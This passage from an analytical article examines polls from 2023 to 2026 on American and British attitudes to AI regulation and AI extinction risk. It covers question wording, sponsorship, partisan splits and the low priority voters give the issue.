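In the bottom row, support for a ban over no regulation rose by 15 points, far more than the 5.5-point margin of error on the change. Nearly all of the rise came from fewer people answering "not sure", while support for no regulation hardly fell. Among people who picked a side, the ban's share rose by only six points, which is about as much as chance alone could produce. The other two rows barely change on that measure.

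The drop in unsure respondents may have come from voters making up their minds during 17 months of news about AI, or from a change in AIPI's weighting. In 2026 AIPI gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, a step it does not list for January 2025, and inattentive people may be especially likely to tick "not sure". The safety option had also changed. In the January 2025 version, a government board had to certify a model before its release, whereas AIPI's account of the 2026 version mentions no board and adds protection against AI escaping human control. The comparison rules out a collapse in support for regulation after the policy shift, but it is poor evidence for a surge.

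Voters were not persuaded by Trump and Vance's argument that staying ahead, above all of China, required lighter rules. In AIPI's January poll, 45% thought the better way to keep America's lead was to restrict China's access through export controls and security requirements, while 25% preferred subsidies and less regulation. Democrats and Republicans split almost identically. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Gallup likewise found that Americans would rather keep rules for safety and data security even if development slows.

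In the summer of 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that opposed regulation as a threat to American dominance. Shortly afterwards, the University of Maryland's research centre CISSM tested public support for five proposals to regulate AI that were then before Congress. Majorities of both parties supported all five, although respondents were receptive to the argument that rules might harm innovation, according to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

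The polling firm Public First (2025) found that Americans supported a wide range of AI policies "in the abstract", but that there was "lessening enthusiasm" for putting specific ones into effect now. This fits the suspicion that the repeated 64% results reflected a general mood more than support for specific policies.

International cooperation, one of the things American officials reportedly disliked in the Paris declaration, also had fairly weak support among American voters. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 55% favoured coordinating safety standards with allies and 26% opposed it. Among both Democrats and Republicans, this was the least popular of 15 measures for which AIPI compared the parties, and domestic rules had more support.

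### The autumn of 2026

By September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents, large majorities of Americans wanted safety standards and slower AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% would not. In the same poll, 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% said the companies should slow down. Labow's AP-NORC poll, from the last week of September, found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

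These results alone don't show that opinion had changed, because neither pollster reports an earlier answer to the same question. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October, six points more than in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. If both polls had 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 1.7, the margin of error on the change would be about 5.5 points. The rise is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than six points. It also began at least ten months after the policy shift, so it looks more like a response to the events of 2026 than a backlash against Vance's speech in Paris.

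In the summer, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% favoured letting the federal government block a risky AI system. According to AIPI, the federal proposals at that point still differed on whether pre-release review of the most capable models should be voluntary or compulsory. The three newer proposals that Transformer compared in December all include a power to block dangerous models. So by late 2026 some American legislators were moving back towards the public's position, although they had not passed anything.

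Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to some questions and quite different answers to others.

| Poll | Position | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, California, September 2024 | Supports SB 1047 | 68 | 53 |
| AIPI, January 2025 | Prefers safety mandates to no regulation | 74 | 74 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Prefers safety mandates to no regulation | 82 | 77 |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76 | 54 |
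| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Wants more regulation | 74 | 61 |

Democrats and Republicans are closest when the alternative is no regulation at all. They differ more when asked whether AI is moving too fast or needs more regulation than it has. A Republican who is satisfied with Trump's handling of AI can oppose having no regulation and still see no need for more rules. The parties also differ over institutions. In January 2025, 63% of Democrats but only 48% of Republicans wanted Congress to give the American AI Safety Institute, created under Biden, a permanent legal basis.

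Polls give conflicting results on age. AIPI found in June 2026 that voters aged 18 to 34 were the least concerned about AI. Only 50% of them preferred required government review of powerful models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. But in Pew's much larger survey that month, adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 50 to 64. Pew's results are more reliable because AIPI's smallest age groups contain only about 200 people from opt-in panels, so young voters may not really be more reluctant to regulate AI.

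Americans agree much less about who should write the rules. When Navigator Research let people pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 33% a new federal agency. Politicians would have to create either body, but neither party is widely trusted on AI. Labow found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

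## How much do the answers depend on wording, sponsor and attention?

Between 16% and 75% of people appear to fear that AI will end or endanger humanity, depending on the question. Polls find majority support for regulation much more consistently, whoever pays for them, although sponsors affect how large the majorities look. But few American voters rank AI among the issues that matter most to them, so politicians can ignore both the fear and the support for regulation with little electoral risk.

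### Six questions about the end of humanity

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list of eleven. Ten weeks later, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 Americans how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity". The Argument, an American political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The table compares the results of these polls with those of three other questions.

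| What respondents had to judge | Poll | Share (%) | Strongest answer only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, Britain, mid-2023 | 17 | – |
| The same | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 16 | – |
| Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | The Argument, US voters, May–June 2026 | 27 | – |
| How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | YouGov, US, 2023 to 2026 | 36 to 46 | 16 (June 2025) |
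| How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity at some point | Yahoo/YouGov, US, October 2025 | 53 | 20 |
| How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | 73 | 38 |
| How concerned they are that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | YouGov, Britain, December 2025 | 75 | 29 |

Picking from the list is the strictest measure of concern about AI, because respondents can choose only three threats. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, but that nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are more so, will leave it out. The voters in The Argument's poll had no such limit, but they had to call extinction likely to be counted.

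The word "concerned" is vaguer. Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, points out that people who use it may be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who puts the chance at 2% can truthfully say they are very concerned. People also express concern readily. In April 2023, YouGov found that 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and 10% were concerned about all nine causes it listed. When Americans had to choose three causes in August 2025, only 2% chose aliens.

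The two highest figures come from questions about what AI "could" do. Someone can think that AI could threaten humanity but probably won't, and a threat can fall well short of extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% also includes people who worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

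The Yahoo/YouGov question set no time limit, which matters a great deal in interpreting its 53%, the result that looks most alarming because it is about the likelihood of destruction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. When YouGov asked without a time limit that same month, 44% said it was at least somewhat likely. The Yahoo/YouGov results also include no "not sure" answers, although up to a quarter of respondents gave that answer to the poll's other questions about AI.

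Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, probably raised the 53% further. In the same questions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least about 24% of respondents rated both predictions likely. Few people can have a worked-out view that combines the two, though they are not strictly contradictory. Many respondents may have used "somewhat likely" to mean "possible".

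Comparing these polls by date without accounting for their wording gives a misleading impression of large swings in opinion. Fear appears to rise from 16% to 53% in the ten weeks between August and October 2025, fall to 27% by the following June, and reach 73% in September. YouGov's trend question rose by only two points between June 2025 and April 2026. Such comparisons are tempting because there are many polls but few good series. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and still found a lack of high-quality tracking studies.

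### What happened when pollsters changed the question

YouGov's first poll on extinction, on 3 April 2023, drew complaints that it had led people towards worry. Before the question about the end of the human race, respondents had answered one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In response, YouGov polled 1,000 adult citizens a few days later with a revised version. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about risks to the end, and asked about AI alongside eight other causes of extinction. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did, and the result was again 46%.

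This is reassuring about the trend question, whose position in the survey has moved over the years, but it isn't conclusive. The repeat could have missed a difference of up to four points if its design effect was like that of YouGov's other polls. YouGov also made several changes at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the mention of "profound risks" should have lowered concern, while a run of questions about the end of the world may have raised it.

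The repeat did show one odd effect of wording. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43% were concerned. When it named causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so, although it makes no sense to worry more about one cause of extinction than about extinction itself. A named cause is easier to picture, which may explain the difference. The gap for AI is small enough to be chance, but the gap for nuclear weapons is not. YouGov also found in 2026 that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly below its figure for AI that April.

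Wording made more difference to support for a pause in AI research. YouGov's original question was one-sided. It told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and quoted their fears, but gave no opposing view. When YouGov repeated the question, it randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. Rethink Priorities then asked 2,444 Americans its own version, which said that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and that others disagreed.

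| Poll, April 2023 | Case presented | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Support among those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | For a pause | 69 | 13 | 84 |
| YouGov, repeat | For a pause | 61 | 19 | 76 |
| YouGov, repeat | Both sides | 60 | 20 | 75 |
| YouGov, repeat | Neither side | 57 | 22 | 72 |
| Rethink Priorities | Both sides | 51 | 25 | 67 |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But each version in the repeat went to only about 330 people, so the test could not reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. Wording cannot explain the drop from 69% to 61%, because both polls used the same words. News of the open letter may have faded in the days between the polls, or the different questions beforehand may have changed the answers. Support for a pause was 18 points lower in Rethink Priorities' version than in the first poll. Supporters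 still outnumbered opponents by two to one, but the 69% figure was the highest of the five results.

Nearly identical questions can produce quite different results. In January 2023, Monmouth University found Americans 55% to 41% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question in April and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed, even though its respondents were more optimistic about AI. In its poll, 48% expected more good than harm and 31% expected more harm, compared with 9% and 41% in Monmouth's. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answers to choose from. ChatGPT also received three months of publicity between the polls, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

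### Do sponsors get the answers they want?

A poll from a sponsor with different aims makes a useful check on those of the safety groups, ControlAI and AIPI. In 2024 the firm Public First surveyed over 2,000 British adults for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which promotes policies to "accelerate innovation". The results are in Dupont, Baron and colleagues (2024), *What does the public think about AI?*

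On two questions, the public looks much less keen on regulation than in the safety groups' polls. Public First found that 56% agreed lawmakers should move cautiously before making new rules, to avoid unintended consequences. Asked to choose, 43% wanted Britain to develop AI responsibly and 39% wanted it to stay at the technological frontier. With a sample of that size, the four-point lead could easily be due to chance.

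The wording of both questions favours the sponsor's view, though. Hardly anyone favours careless lawmaking, and the statement included a reason to agree. The forced choice described responsible development as "slowing down and letting other countries like China take the lead", but mentioned no danger in racing ahead. The safety groups' wording favours the opposite view when they ask whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe but mention no drawback.

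The rest of Public First's results were much like ControlAI's. Public First found that 68% supported an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety, 63% supported keeping track of data centres and advanced chips, and 61% supported regular global conferences on AI, much like the summits. It also found that 51% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a bad idea and 21% thought it was a good one. Support for making AI companies legally liable for harm was 70%, compared with 79% and 82% in ControlAI's polls. The figure may be lower because Public First let people say that a policy was unnecessary now but might be needed later.

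The answers a poll offers can affect its results more than who sponsors it. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists a Public First poll in which 33% wanted to slow AI development, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace. AIPI's figure of 72% for slowing down came from a question that asked people to choose between slowing down and speeding up. Many of that 72% might well have chosen the current pace if it had been an option.

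Sponsors have more freedom in how they publicise results. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs*, the press release for the British poll, reports the large majorities for labelling AI content and for liability. But it calls the 56% a "solid majority" and gives the split of 43% to 39% without mentioning China. It also leaves out that 40% of respondents wanted to slow the development of advanced AI and 10% wanted to speed it up.

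Pollsters that aren't campaigning on AI also find majorities for regulation. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) found 72% support for AI laws in its British survey, and its full report, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), shows that support was equally high among people with left-wing and right-wing views. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. Monmouth's figure was lower, at 55%, but still a majority.

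People's tendency to agree with survey statements could inflate all of these figures, whoever the pollster is, because it is easy to agree that guardrails are important. But in a 2023 Ipsos poll listed by AI Impacts, Americans had to choose which of two risks was bigger, and 75% chose unchecked development of AI while 21% chose government regulation slowing AI down. The tendency to agree cannot explain that result. Sponsorship therefore does not account for the public's preference for rules, though it is a good reason to distrust the exact size of any majority in a press release.

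### Concern without priority

All these polls name AI in their questions. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, instead asked 1,452 people in Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. They estimate that 9% of British adults would mention AI, about half the share who had picked it from YouGov's list a year earlier. A larger share named climate change unprompted (58%) than had picked it from the list (38%).

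Elsey and Moss note that nearly all their respondents named three causes, whereas YouGov's seem to have picked about two on average. The extra choices should have raised the figure for AI, which makes its fall more striking. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may keep quiet about it for fear of looking silly. The difference hardly matters to a politician, since neither group is likely to bring the subject up.

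American polls show a similar pattern. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 72% of respondents worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, and 4% thought it the most likely cause of human extinction. Three years later, The Argument found that 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, while 25% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not put it in their top two.

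That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue, or roughly 7% of the 27% who expected it. About 5% of the other voters ranked AI that highly. Rounding makes these figures rough, but voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were apparently only slightly more likely to rank it as a top issue. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly must have had other concerns, perhaps jobs.

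This is why an 86% majority for safety standards can put so little pressure on politicians. A politician who ignores it loses only the supporters who would switch their vote over AI, probably a fraction of the 6%. AI companies, by contrast, care about the rules every day and can lobby against them. Low salience also leaves politicians free to regulate, because few voters would punish them for that either, but it gives them no electoral reason to hurry.

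Other subjects dominated the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, despite months of news about rogue AI agents. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). In an AP-NORC survey, living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found in June that people most often named the cost of living, the NHS and the economy as important issues facing the country (ONS, 2026).

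Four days before the midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That opposition is not evidence that AI would change anyone's vote. Better evidence would be a steady rise in the share of people who name AI when pollsters ask, in the same words each time, what the country's most important problem is. AI Impacts put that share below 1% in 2023. The Argument's 6% does not show a rise, because its voters named two issues. Another sign would be if people who expect a catastrophe started to rank AI much higher than other voters do.

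There are some early hints that AI could become an election issue. The New York Times and Siena now ask which party voters trust more on AI, and pollsters rarely ask about issues they think are irrelevant to an election. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in that poll. But neither party yet has much to gain or lose, since AP-NORC found them almost level that month. EconoTimes also cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, a local grievance that could affect votes even if voters don't fear extinction.

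The importance voters give to AI could also change abruptly. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compares AI with abortion. He says polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but how badly this would hurt Republicans became clear only when the Supreme Court did it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI.
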